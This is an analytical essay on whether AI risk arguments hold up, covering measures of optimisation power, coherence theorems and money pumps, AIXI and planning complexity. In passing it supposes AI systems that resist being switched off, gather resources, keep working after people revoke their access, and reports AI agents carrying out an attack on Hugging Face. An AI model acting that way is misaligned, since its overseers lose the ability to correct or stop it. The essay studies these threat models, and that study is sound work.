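The score also depends heavily on the default. One example in a discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* is a robot that tidies a room. Without the robot, the room had only a 1 in 2,048 chance of ending up tidy, so the robot scores 11 bits. If the owner had a flatmate who tidied the room half the time, the same robot doing the same work would score 1 bit. Another commenter said that finding the right default is "the entire problem, basically". Getting a taco is easier in Berkeley than in a desert, but working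 out how much easier is most of what the measure was meant to do.

One reply is to replace beliefs with a controlled experiment. We set up the same messy room twice, put the robot in only one of them, and compare the results. This works well for a robot in a room, as long as we don't count the robot itself as a difference between the rooms. The method works less well elsewhere. In Filan's building with a backup heating controller, the main controller would score about zero. A tree has no separate part we could remove to see what would happen without the optimiser.

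Rare results are also hard to measure, since estimating a chance of 1 in 2,048 would take thousands of trials. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) avoids this problem for some AI systems by using the probabilities that a model itself assigns to the right answer. A component that raises the chance of success from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 2⁻¹⁰ counts as 90 bits, even though the system would almost always fail either way and a test of success rates would show no difference. Comparing tasks still requires stating the distribution, the budget and the unit.

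Other recent proposals fix the default in advance. In *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence*, Chattopadhyay (2026) measures how much a system raises the probability of valid results that would otherwise be rare. If such results have a 1 in 1,000 chance by default and the system raises this to 1 in 2, the score is (0.5 − 0.001)/0.001 = 499. Chattopadhyay also proves that such an increase requires a minimum departure from the default probabilities, here 3.98 bits, which resembles Garrabrant's least disturbance. But we must first choose the default, the test of validity and how finely to distinguish results. For a system that writes text, the default could be a crude statistical model of word sequences or a weaker language model, and the score will generally depend on which we use.

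The choice is easier when a system can affect the world in only one way. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) considers an AI that influences a person only by sending messages. Any acceptable measure of the AI's power must be exactly zero if its messages have no effect, and must reflect its ability to change outcomes rather than its luck in having good outcomes available. An AI agent with access to email, money and computers has no single channel that we could close.

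### Effort and resources

Optimisation power also does not measure the resources used to reach a result. A commenter in a 2012 discussion, *How to measure optimisation power*, objected that the highest score goes to exhaustive search, the crude method of trying every possibility. The reply was that we should score a whole physical system, including its hardware and power supply. An AI that was destroyed after a year, while still searching, would score zero because it had achieved nothing.

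This reply deals with systems that run out of time, but the measure still doesn't distinguish hard problems from easy ones. Suppose one program is given two numbers and has to find what must be added to the first to get the second. Another has to find the true-or-false settings that make a complicated logical formula true. If each problem has only one right answer, a string of 1,000 binary digits, both programs score 1,000 bits for finding it. The first program only has to subtract, while nobody knows a method for the second problem that is fast on every formula.

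Yudkowsky accepts that his measure doesn't capture effort, because a problem that is hard for one mind may be easy for another. A commenter later described power as the effect we observe a mind having on the world, and effort as depending on how the mind searches and the resources each step uses.

For the risk argument, power matters more than effort, since a plan to disable an electricity grid is just as dangerous if an AI finds it by brute force. But effort affects how often an AI could find such plans, and how much its abilities would grow with a bigger computer. We also need to know how much of the power belongs to the system itself. The economist Robin Hanson asked Yudkowsky what distinguishes optimisation power from wealth, which also lets people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky answered that he defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", rather than as a number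 of bits in one domain.

Recent work treats efficiency as a separate quantity. *Efficiency Matters in Autonomous Research* (2026) compares several standard search methods by how much they improve a result for each resource-intensive test. It finds that no method is the most efficient on every task, and that a system's efficiency is distinct from the quality of its final result. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, compares the number of moves an AI needs to solve each one with the number people need. This gives a clear standard of comparison, but it doesn't count the computation between moves. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) instead divides the physical work done towards a goal by the amount of information the system irreversibly processes. An AI could do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so calling it efficient means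 little without specifying the resource being counted.

### Comparing optimisers without a unit

A concept can be sound even if it has no unit of measurement. Mohs's scale ranks minerals by which can scratch which, and it correctly predicts that diamond will scratch glass even though its numbers don't measure amounts of hardness. Yudkowsky didn't expect anyone to calculate exact optimisation powers for most real problems, but offered the idea as a "gold standard" for judging practical methods.

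Some arguments about risk only require that amounts of optimisation can be ranked. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent's optimising power by a number *k* with no unit. At *k* = 0, the agent leaves the default probabilities unchanged. Raising *k* never lowers the expected value of the outcome by the agent's own standards, and as *k* grows without limit, the probability that the agent reaches states it values about as highly as possible approaches 1.

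In their example, an agent controls two railway switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last causes a crash. The agent agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1. If all four settings are equally likely at first, one optimiser that fits the definition follows the softmax formula, with *k* in place of β. The expected value to people falls from 0.5 at *k* = 0 to 0.26 at *k* = 10 and 0.006 at *k* = 50.

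Cross and colleagues prove that, in a finite world where people consider no state perfect, one wrongly valued state is enough to make such a catastrophe possible. This doesn't establish how likely training is to produce that error. We also can't use *k* to compare real systems, because doubling all the agent's values and halving *k* would leave its behaviour the same, and an agent that went straight to its favourite state at any *k* above zero would also fit the definition. We can therefore argue that enough optimisation of a slightly wrong objective would be disastrous, but we can't work out from this how close any existing AI is to that point.

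We may not even be able to rank systems by optimisation power when their goals differ. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined giving two identical agents different tasks, one easy and one impossible. We could call the agents equally powerful because they are identical, or call the one with the easy task more powerful because only it succeeds. "More powerful" has a clear meaning if both systems have the same task, default and resources. To call one AI more powerful in general, we have to say which tasks we mean and how much each one counts.

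A successful measure would have to make these choices explicit. It should give zero to a system that makes no difference, and it shouldn't change when someone rescales the utilities or lists outcomes that can't happen. It should also provide information that expected utility doesn't. For the risk argument, the most useful information would be how well a system does when others try to stop it. One participant in *How to measure optimisation power* noted that exhaustive search may look immensely powerful when nothing interferes, but that its power would drop close to zero against competent opponents. Two AI agents might each normally finish 95 per cent of their jobs. If someone revokes their passwords and one then finishes 5 per cent while the other finishes 90, the second is much closer to the system that the risk argument describes.

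## Does competence force a system to maximise expected utility?

The risk argument usually models a powerful AI as an expected utility maximiser, like the delivery robot that chose between the drone and the van. Developers don't write a utility function into a language model, so we need some other reason to expect its descendants to behave as if they had one. Coherence arguments try to derive that reason from competence alone:

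1. An agent that can't be represented as an expected utility maximiser is liable to follow a dominated strategy. Another available strategy would have been better in some way the agent cares about, and worse in none.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So it will be possible to represent sufficiently advanced AI as an expected utility maximiser.

We can represent an agent as an expected utility maximiser if a maximiser with some utility function would make all the same choices. The agent needn't contain the function or calculate with it.

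The philosopher Adam Bales examined the argument in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2025) and concluded that it fails. Riley Harris's summary of the paper adds the claim that we can predict the behaviour of agents that maximise expected utility, which the argument needs in order to be useful. Rohin Shah disputes this added claim, while the philosopher Elliott Thornley denies the first premise.

### The axioms and the money pump

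John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that we can represent an agent as an expected utility maximiser exactly when its preferences over gambles meet four conditions, or axioms:

1. Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
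3. Independence: if it prefers tea to coffee, it prefers a 50 per cent chance of tea to a 50 per cent chance of coffee, provided it gets water otherwise in both cases.
4. Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers a gamble between X and Z to getting Y for certain if X is likely enough, but not if X is too unlikely.

The utilities come from the agent's attitudes to gambles. Suppose we assign the delivery robot a utility of 10 for a parcel that arrives today and 0 for a lost one. If the robot is indifferent between delivering the parcel tomorrow for certain and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of delivering it today and a 40 per cent chance of losing it, then delivering it tomorrow must have a utility of 6.

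This theorem has nothing to do with dominated strategies. People connect the two with money pumps, which are sequences of trades that leave an agent paying for something it could have kept for free. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines an academic in 1955 who is offered a full professorship at $5,000. She would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because the pay is much better. She prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship, because it is more prestigious and pays only a little less. For the same reason, she prefers the full professorship to the associate one. The dean charges her $20 for each change of contract, so after three changes she has her original offer back and is $60 poorer.

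If she knew about all the offers in advance, she could escape. She would foresee that taking the associate professorship would lead her to pay for the full one again, so she would stop at the assistant professorship. Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers. The dean first asks for $20 to leave her alone with the full professorship. If she refuses, he offers to swap it for the associate professorship, and if she refuses that, for the assistant one. She reasons backwards:

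1. At the last offer, she would take the assistant professorship, which she prefers to the full one.
2. Refusing the associate professorship would therefore leave her as an assistant professor. She would rather be an associate professor, so she would accept.
3. Refusing to pay the $20 would therefore leave her as an associate professor. She would rather be a full professor, even with $20 less, so she pays.

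She could have kept the same contract for nothing by refusing all three offers, so foresight doesn't protect her from her circular preferences.

Circular preferences can be costly even if nobody is trying to exploit them. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* gives Omohundro's example of someone who prefers Oakland to San Francisco, San Francisco to San Jose, and San Jose to Oakland, and so wastes a lot of money on taxis.

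### Any behaviour maximises something

Shah argued in 2018 that the conclusion of the coherence argument is empty. For a robot that only twitches, we can define a utility function that gives an action 1 if the robot would take it after the history so far, and 0 otherwise. If the robot twitches left, right and left again, it scores 3, and no other three movements would score as much. The robot therefore maximises this function, and we can define a similar function for any other behaviour.

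(A co-author of an earlier paper with the same construction pointed out that the score should stay at 0 after any departure from the pattern. Otherwise the robot might do better by briefly doing something else to avoid destruction and then collecting points for longer.)

Shah's robot does nothing to prevent its own breakdown, whereas a robot with the goal of twitching as much as possible might stockpile spare parts and resist anyone who tried to switch it off. If we know only that we can represent an AI as a maximiser, we can't tell which kind of robot it resembles.

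The same freedom in choosing a utility function weakens money-pump arguments. A traveller who pays to fly to Paris and back ends up where she started with less money, but the airline hasn't exploited her, because she wanted the trip. The academic might likewise enjoy changing contracts. Gustafsson replies that we should treat two outcomes as the same if it would be irrational to prefer one to the other, and that it is irrational to care about past trades for their own sake. He may be right about rationality, but the risk argument depends on a prediction about what an AI will care about.

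Shah argues that mathematics alone can't show that AI will have goals, though he doesn't deny that it probably will. He imagines a universe that an AI could predict perfectly. There would be no gambles, so the axioms would require little more than a transitive ranking of outcomes, and nobody would infer from this that the AI would take over the world. But AI would surely be no safer there than in our universe, so the danger must come from what the AI ranks highly.

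### When is it useful to describe a system as a maximiser?

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), Ronny Fernandez accepts that Shah's argument is sound but thinks it misses the point, which is whether the best way to predict a system is to model it as a maximiser. This is close to Yudkowsky's message-length test. A program that prints "it twitches again" predicts the twitching robot perfectly, while one that modelled the world and calculated which movement would maximise the robot's utility would be far longer and no more accurate. No one could write down that utility function without first knowing how the robot would twitch.

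Shah replied that this proves too much, since many of his relatives predict their laptops best by imagining that the laptops want something, yet have no reason to fear that the laptops will take over. One commenter answered that a good definition should cover harmless optimisers too, such as mice, and that the danger rises with how powerful an optimiser the best model describes. Another objected that, in practice, we would have to work out how a new AI behaves to find out whether it is best modelled as a maximiser, and we could then check directly whether it deceives people.

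A related reply appeals to complexity. If a robot's movements depended arbitrarily on its whole history, it would need a table with an entry for every possible history. After 300 yes-or-no observations there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, possible histories, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Real machines must therefore act on much more compact rules. If a robot acts on a simple utility function, such as one point for each parcel delivered, we can predict that it won't drive in circles.

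Shah agrees that an agent with an explicit utility function would usually behave as though it had goals, because the function would have to be fairly simple. But a rule or mechanism can be very simple without involving a goal, such as the rule "always take the option labelled A" or a random-number generator wired to a motor.

### A theorem about where an agent ends up

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) avoids Shah's trick by making utility depend only on the final state of the world. Suppose a robot can move between any two of three rooms in one step, and only the room it ends in matters. If always staying put is optimal, the kitchen must be at least as good as the hall, because a robot in the kitchen could move to the hall but doesn't. By the same reasoning, the hall must be at least as good as the kitchen. This applies to every pair of rooms, so always staying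 put is optimal only if all three are equally good. Always going to the kitchen, however, is optimal for a utility function that assigns 1 to the kitchen and 0 to the other rooms.

The general proof works backwards from the final states, giving each earlier state the value of the best final state the agent can reach from it. If the agent sometimes chooses X over Y and sometimes Y over X at the same step, both choices can be optimal only if X and Y have equal value, and then the final states it reaches from them must have equal value too. If such contradictions link all the final states, the agent's behaviour is optimal only if they all have equal value. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that if the contradictions don't link every final state, the behaviour is optimal under some ranking that doesn't tie them all.

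The theorem doesn't involve trades or exploiters, so the objection that nobody will try to money-pump an AI doesn't apply to it. It also extends to agents that are only approximately optimal. But it assumes that the agent always knows the current state and what each action will do, and the proof fails if the agent is unsure which state it is in.

More importantly for the risk argument, the theorem assumes that only the final state has value. If earlier steps can also have value, we can reward whatever the robot does at each step, and every policy becomes optimal again. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that coherence constrains an agent when it is mainly trying to influence things far in the future. A commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* accepted that maximisers of this restricted kind are more likely to be frightening, but asked why we should expect a superintelligence to be one, a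 question the theorem can't settle.

### Coherence as a pressure

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that a system can look coherent without being coherent. In her example, a software assistant buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. The assistant upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week, $1 more than at first, and still can't go to the morning classes.

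An observer could explain this by supposing that the assistant likes prices with certain prime factors. But if it actually favours a better membership and more money for its owner, and weighs them differently each time, it has a reason to correct itself, like the AI assistant that kept renting and cancelling servers. Its makers also have a reason to correct it, and a rival assistant without the fault might replace it.

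Grace compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy sitting there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars behave identically, but we expect the second one to drive off eventually.

She also guesses that the pressure would leave an agent's goals roughly unchanged. If an agent will trade anywhere from 10 to 15 blue balls for a red one, correcting the inconsistency is much more likely to leave it with a fixed rate of about 12 than to give it an unrelated desire, such as riding a dolphin. The agent then wastes less, so it gets what it wants more effectively.

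Grace admits that nobody knows how strong this pressure is. Humans have been around for hundreds of thousands of years and still violate expected utility theory in the Allais paradox. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference implies that 0.11 times the utility of $1 million is more than 0.10 times the utility of $5 million. The second implies that it is less, so no utility function fits both preferences.

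In the comments on Grace's essay, she and Shah found that they mostly agreed. A system has weak goals if outcomes sometimes affect its decisions, and strong goals if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. Coherence arguments give a system with weak goals a reason to develop strong ones, but they don't show that an intelligent system must have weak goals to begin with. Shah thinks that claim is the less secure step in the argument for risk.

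The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a more basic problem in the same discussion. Nobody, he said, had explained what it means for a real system to be a coherent maximiser. If we define a system's preferences by its behaviour, the twitching robot counts as one. To define them by its internal workings, we need to know which parts count as preferences, and Grace herself relies partly on behaviour to decide this.

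Ngo compares utility to the health points of a character in a video game. We could prove theorems about health points, such as that having more is always better, and they correspond to something real, since people die if they suffer too much damage. But a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible wouldn't know where to start. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that proving doctors should use something like health points to decide whom to treat first would be a great advance. Ngo agreed that this could help with such decisions but not with building a liver. Similarly, utility may be useful for thinking about an AI's trade-offs but a poor guide to how its goals work internally.

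### Preferences with gaps

Thornley objected in 2023 that no theorem establishes the first premise of the coherence argument. He went through the theorems that people usually cite.

| Theorem | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | We can represent preferences that meet certain axioms by expected utility | Any link to dominated strategies |
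| Dutch book theorems | Beliefs that break the rules of probability expose an agent to a certain loss | Any constraint on preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions work like probabilities | Preferences and dominated strategies |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some suitable set of probabilities | Agents without complete and transitive preferences |

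The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that competence forces a system to maximise expected utility, but it assumes Completeness, and Thornley sees no good reason to expect this of an AI. Suppose a woman can't rank a Fabergé egg against her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it to the album. But she still can't rank the egg with a dollar against the album. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and no utility function can represent it. The album would need the same utility as the egg and the same utility as the egg with a dollar, yet she prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone.

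A gap in her preferences seems to leave her open to exploitation. Suppose she starts with the egg and a dollar, and swaps them for the album because she prefers neither. For the same reason, she then swaps the album for the egg alone, and has lost a dollar. Thornley answers that nothing forced her to make the second swap. She could make it a rule never to choose an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. Having turned down the egg with a dollar, she would then refuse the egg alone and keep the album. The rule doesn't require her to act against any preference, because she never preferred the egg to the album.

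Thornley shows that this holds in general if the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows what offers are coming and can predict its own later choices. Such an agent wouldn't enter a sequence of trades if every result were worse than something it had to give up at the start. It therefore always has a permissible option left, and the rule never forces it to take something worse than another available option.

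Shah thought the claim that there are no coherence theorems was misleading. He proved a small one: if an agent has a fixed price for every switch between possible worlds, and nobody can pump money from it, then its strict preferences contain no cycles. Thornley pointed out that this doesn't establish the stronger form of transitivity that expected utility requires, and Shah noted that a price for every switch already assumes Completeness. They agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about whether an informal statement of a theorem has to mention such assumptions.

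### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied to Thornley in the comments that if an agent had no preference between two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped to complete a money pump, and he didn't expect the agent to object. He argued that adding this to the complete class theorem would give a coherence theorem after all. Thornley responded that an agent following the rule he had proposed would object to the swap that completed the pump.

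Yudkowsky then asked for an example of behaviour by such an agent that was incoherent but not dominated. He said that a rock isn't dominated either, but only because it has no preferences. Thornley answered that we can represent a rock as indifferent between everything, while his agent has real preferences and can be as powerful as we like.

A simple example would be an agent that keeps what it has unless someone offers it something it strictly prefers. It makes these choices on three separate occasions:

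1. Holding the egg, it refuses the album.
2. Holding the album, it refuses the egg with a dollar.
3. Holding the egg, it accepts the egg with a dollar.

A utility maximiser would make all three choices only if it valued the egg at least as much as the album, the album at least as much as the egg with a dollar, and the egg with a dollar at least as much as the egg alone. It would therefore have to value all three equally. So by Wentworth and Lorell's standard, the agent's choices are optimal only if it doesn't care which of the three it gets. Yet the agent never ends up with something it likes less than the alternative.

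The agent can follow a dominated strategy if the offers come in sequence. Suppose it holds the egg and could swap it for the album, and then swap the album for the egg and a dollar. If it refuses the first swap, it misses a free dollar, which is as much a dominated strategy as losing one. To avoid this, it has to compare whole plans beforehand and reject any whose result it likes less than another's, which requires knowing which offers are coming. Thornley later became less confident that it is fair to assume advanced AI will have this knowledge.

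### Gustafsson's defence of Completeness

Gustafsson agrees that the simple pump doesn't force an agent with gaps to lose anything, but he constructs another that he thinks does. Suppose the woman starts with the egg and $2, and can't rank any package that includes the egg against any that includes the album. An exploiter makes her up to four offers, and the first one she accepts ends the sequence.

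| Offer | If she accepts, she has | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The egg and $1 | She gets offer 2 |
| 2 | The egg | She gets offer 3 |
| 3 | The album and $1 | She gets offer 4 |
| 4 | The album | She keeps the egg and $2 |

At offer 4 she might choose either. Refusing offer 3 could therefore leave her with the album alone, which is worse than the album and $1, and couldn't lead to anything she prefers to the album and $1. Gustafsson argues that a rational agent would accept offer 3 as a precaution. At offer 2 she therefore faces a choice between the egg now and the album with $1 later, and again she might choose either. So refusing offer 1 could leave her with the egg alone, and couldn't lead to anything she prefers to the egg and $1. She therefore accepts offer 1 and has paid a dollar to keep the egg, though she could have kept the egg and all her money by refusing every offer.

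A natural response is that she should plan to refuse every offer and then do so, since nothing in her preferences stops her. Gustafsson considers a version of this response, the Conservative Approach, on which you follow a plan you have adopted unless you prefer to deviate. This is very close to Thornley's rule. Gustafsson accepts that his pump would fail if rationality *required* people to follow the Conservative Approach, but he doesn't think it does. By the time she reaches offer 4, the earlier offers are gone, and it is hard to see why taking the album would be irrational if she doesn't prefer what she has.

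Even if Gustafsson is right about rationality, an AI could have a habit of sticking to its plans without being rationally required to, and the habit would still protect it from the pump. Gustafsson also says explicitly that he isn't trying to show that consistent preferences are useful. On his account, a preference is irrational if it would lead to exploitation in even one possible situation, however unlikely. But training can only correct faults that show up in training, and a company has little reason to fix a fault that will probably never cost it anything.

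Defences of the other axioms add little support to the coherence argument. Gustafsson assumes Completeness when he defends the versions of Transitivity, Independence and Continuity that the full theorem needs, and he describes his argument for Continuity as only almost a money pump. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) defends Completeness in a different way, but even if preferential gaps are irrational, an AI might still have them.

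Gaps in an AI's preferences could matter a great deal for safety. Suppose an AI had no preference between being switched off at noon and at midnight, and adding a small reward to either option didn't create one. It would have little reason to spend resources on influencing when people switched it off. But gaps alone don't make an AI safe. An AI that couldn't rank eggs against albums might still prefer more of both, and gather resources to get them.

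### Where the preferences come from

In 2026, a commenter defending the original coherence argument said that Shah's objection missed how the argument was supposed to work. The commenter granted that an AI could in principle want to trade in circles for its own sake, but said that if its developers train it by grading later outcomes, the training will eliminate circular strategies and any preference for them. The commenter thought this was why AI agents were able to carry out the attack on Hugging Face.

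Another participant replied that this was a good argument, but that it relied mostly on training. The case for danger has two parts. The first is that the AI cares about outcomes, and the second is that a very competent agent that cares about outcomes will tend to protect itself and acquire resources. Coherence arguments bear only on the second part. Training on outcomes could make an AI care about them, and this participant expected future AI to care about almost nothing else.

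Competence doesn't seem to force a system to maximise expected utility, because a competent agent can have gaps in its preferences. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, so in that sense incompetent systems are maximisers too. But if a system already has preferences about outcomes, and its inconsistencies set it back more than fixing them would, there is pressure to remove them.

That pressure affects how efficiently a system pursues its goals, not how ambitious those goals are. If the academic sorted out her circular preferences, she would choose one of the three contracts and stop paying the dean, but she wouldn't start trying to take over the university.

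## Do physics and computation allow a general optimiser?

An agent can have consistent preferences but not know how to satisfy them. The delivery robot might rank every possible outcome without contradiction, yet need longer than the age of the universe to work out its route.

Whether a general optimiser is possible depends on how good it has to be. A perfect one would choose the best available action in any possible world. Mathematicians have defined such an agent and proved that no computer can run it. The risk argument requires only a system that outperforms people at many kinds of task and can overcome them when they obstruct it. Many of the impossibility results about optimisers rule out only the perfect one.

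### AIXI, the perfect agent

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised AIXI around 2000 as an agent that does as well as possible without knowing in advance what world it is in. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, describe the setting as an exchange of signals. In each round, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. AIXI chooses its action like this:

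1. It lists every environment that a computer program could simulate, including those that involve chance.
2. It gives each environment a starting weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight.
3. After each observation and reward, it multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that the environment gave to them.
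4. For each action it could take now, it works through every possible future, assuming that it will choose as well as possible at each later step. It then averages the total reward over all the environments, according to their weights.
5. It takes the action with the highest average.

The starting weights are a version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Legg and Hutter illustrate it with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people expect 10 to come next, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, followed by 58. If the shortest program for "add two" took 10 bits and the one for the formula took 40, AIXI would initially give "add two" 2³⁰ (about a billion) times as much weight. If the next number were 58, the weight of "add two" would drop to zero.

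AIXI is perfect only in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward, given the starting weights. It can still be unlucky and do worse than a less intelligent agent. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" A player who answers yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player will have learned to say yes every time, but the questioner has secretly decided to shoot any player who says yes to that one. A player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive.

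### Why no computer can run AIXI

The first obstacle is that K, the length of the shortest program that produces a given description, cannot be computed in general. To be sure that a program is the shortest, we have to rule out all the shorter ones. Some of those may run for a very long time, and no general method can determine which of them will eventually stop.

A program can approximate some uncomputable things by revising a provisional answer until it eventually settles on the right one, although nobody can tell when this has happened. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that no program can approximate AIXI even in this weak sense. One reason is that two actions might have exactly the same value. As the estimates improve, each action could appear slightly better in turn, and the program might switch between them for ever.

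This problem goes away if we accept any action whose value is within some small margin of the best. Leike and Hutter proved that a version of AIXI with such a margin can be approximated. They also found that if the agent knows its true environment from the start, an ordinary program can compute a nearly optimal action in finite time. So AIXI is uncomputable mainly because it has to learn about every computable world, and an agent that only has to cope with ours doesn't need to do that.

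A computation that takes a finite time can still take far too long. Hutter's own computable variant of AIXI, AIXItl, limits both the length of the descriptions it considers and the time it spends on each step (Katayama, 2018, *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*). Even a 100-bit limit, equivalent to about a dozen letters of text, allows about 2.5 × 10³⁰ strings. A machine that tested a billion billion of them per second would take about 80,000 years to test them all. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) reports impressive results from a more practical approximation, which samples possible futures instead of examining them all.

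### Ranking imperfect agents

Legg and Hutter use the same ideal to grade agents that fall short of it. They define an agent's universal intelligence as the sum, over all computable environments, of its expected total reward multiplied by the environment's weight of 2^(−K). They consider only environments whose total reward can't exceed 1, so the sum is finite. AIXI has the highest possible score.

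An agent that acts at random scores low because it doesn't exploit even simple regularities. A basic learner that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher. It also scores higher than Deep Blue, which can only play chess. Suppose that describing chess takes 1,000 bits and describing a very simple game takes 20. Playing chess perfectly then adds at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹, to an agent's score, while earning an extra thousandth of the maximum reward in the simple game adds about 10⁻⁹.

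Planning ahead raises the score further. Legg and Hutter imagine a playground slide where resting at the bottom in round k earns 2^(−k−4), climbing earns nothing, and sliding down in the next round earns a larger reward. Over the first two rounds, resting earns 1/32 + 1/64, or about 0.05, while climbing and then sliding earns 1/4. An agent that considers only its next reward stays at the bottom, while one that looks two rewards ahead climbs.

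This score gives "strong but imperfect" a meaning, but no one can calculate it exactly because it depends on K. The ranking of agents can also change with the programming language used to measure the length of the descriptions. Legg and Hutter expect this to matter little for highly intelligent agents, and they don't say how well a human would score.

The score is a poor guide to danger. It gives most weight to very simple environments, and we live in only one world, which may not be simple. A system that could do nothing except break into computers would rank below the basic learner, but it could do far more harm.

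### Planning is hard in the worst case

Even an agent that knows exactly how its world works has to find a plan. STRIPS, a 1971 format for planning problems, describes a situation as a list of statements that are true or false, such as "the door is locked". Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the statements it changes. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete. As *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS₁¹* (2026) explains, this means that a computer can decide it using memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, and that we can efficiently translate every other problem with that property into it.

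Solving a problem can take little memory but a great deal of time. If 50 true-or-false statements describe a situation, there are 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, possible situations. To find out whether a plan exists, a program can pick a halfway situation and check whether the agent can get there from the start, and from there to the goal, using half the allowed steps for each part. It can split each part the same way, and after 50 rounds of halving only single steps are left. The program has to store only about 50 halfway situations at a time, at 50 bits each, or about 2,500 bits in total. But it may have to try an enormous number of halfway situations before it finds ones that work.

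The problem remains PSPACE-complete even if each action changes only one statement and has at most two preconditions. With one precondition, its exact difficulty was still unknown in early 2026.

Planning programs nevertheless work well in many practical settings. *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011) reports Bylander's explanation that successful planners exploit the structure of the particular kind of problem they face. For example, driving a delivery van doesn't change the layout of the streets, so a planner can work out most of a route one district at a time.

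An agent that pursues an objective in the real world has some choice about which problems to solve. If one way of making money requires an intractable calculation, it can look for another. Worst-case hardness is a more serious obstacle when an opponent chooses the problem, as in cryptography, where defenders pick problems they hope nobody can solve quickly.

Sometimes even the shortest plan takes too long to carry out, and then intelligence doesn't help. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs between pegs one at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. A child can learn the rule for choosing the next move, but 50 discs require 2⁵⁰ − 1 moves, which would take 36 million years at one per second.

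Hidden information makes planning harder still. If an agent can always see which state it is in and has a complete list of the states, it can find the best plan in polynomial time. Leike and Hutter note that some planning problems are undecidable when part of the state is hidden and there is no deadline. No program can correctly determine in every such case whether any plan succeeds with at least a given probability. This means no planner can always recognise the best plan, but it still allows for one that usually finds a good plan. People who try to stop an AI also have to plan with hidden information.

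### The hypothesis that fell in October 2026

Nobody has proved that PSPACE-complete problems need more than polynomial time, so the label alone doesn't mean that they are slow to solve. They do need more if P ≠ NP, where P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time and NP is the class whose proposed solutions it can check in polynomial time. Most experts believe that P ≠ NP, but this is unproven.

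Many claims about hardness relied on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting variables to true or false so that every condition on a list holds. Each condition names a setting for each of three variables and requires at least one of them to match. The hypothesis was that every method takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and c is some fixed number above zero. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted it by finding a faster method, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes. An internal Claude model found another, which Anthropic published in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

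The main factor in the running time of OpenAI's method is 2 raised to a multiple of n × log log n ÷ √(log n), where n is the number of variables. As n grows, this exponent shrinks as a fraction of n, but very slowly. If we ignore the constant multiple and use base-2 logarithms, the fraction is 1 for 65,536 variables, so the method saves nothing over trying every setting. For 2¹⁰⁰ variables it is still 0.66. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used the actual constants to show that the method is just an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number far larger than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe.

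The refutation therefore doesn't change what computers can do in practice, but it does show that arguments relying on the hypothesis are unsound. For example, people used the hypothesis to argue that finding the largest group of mutual acquaintances in a network takes exponential time. That conclusion may still be true, but it needs a different argument. The new method also doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

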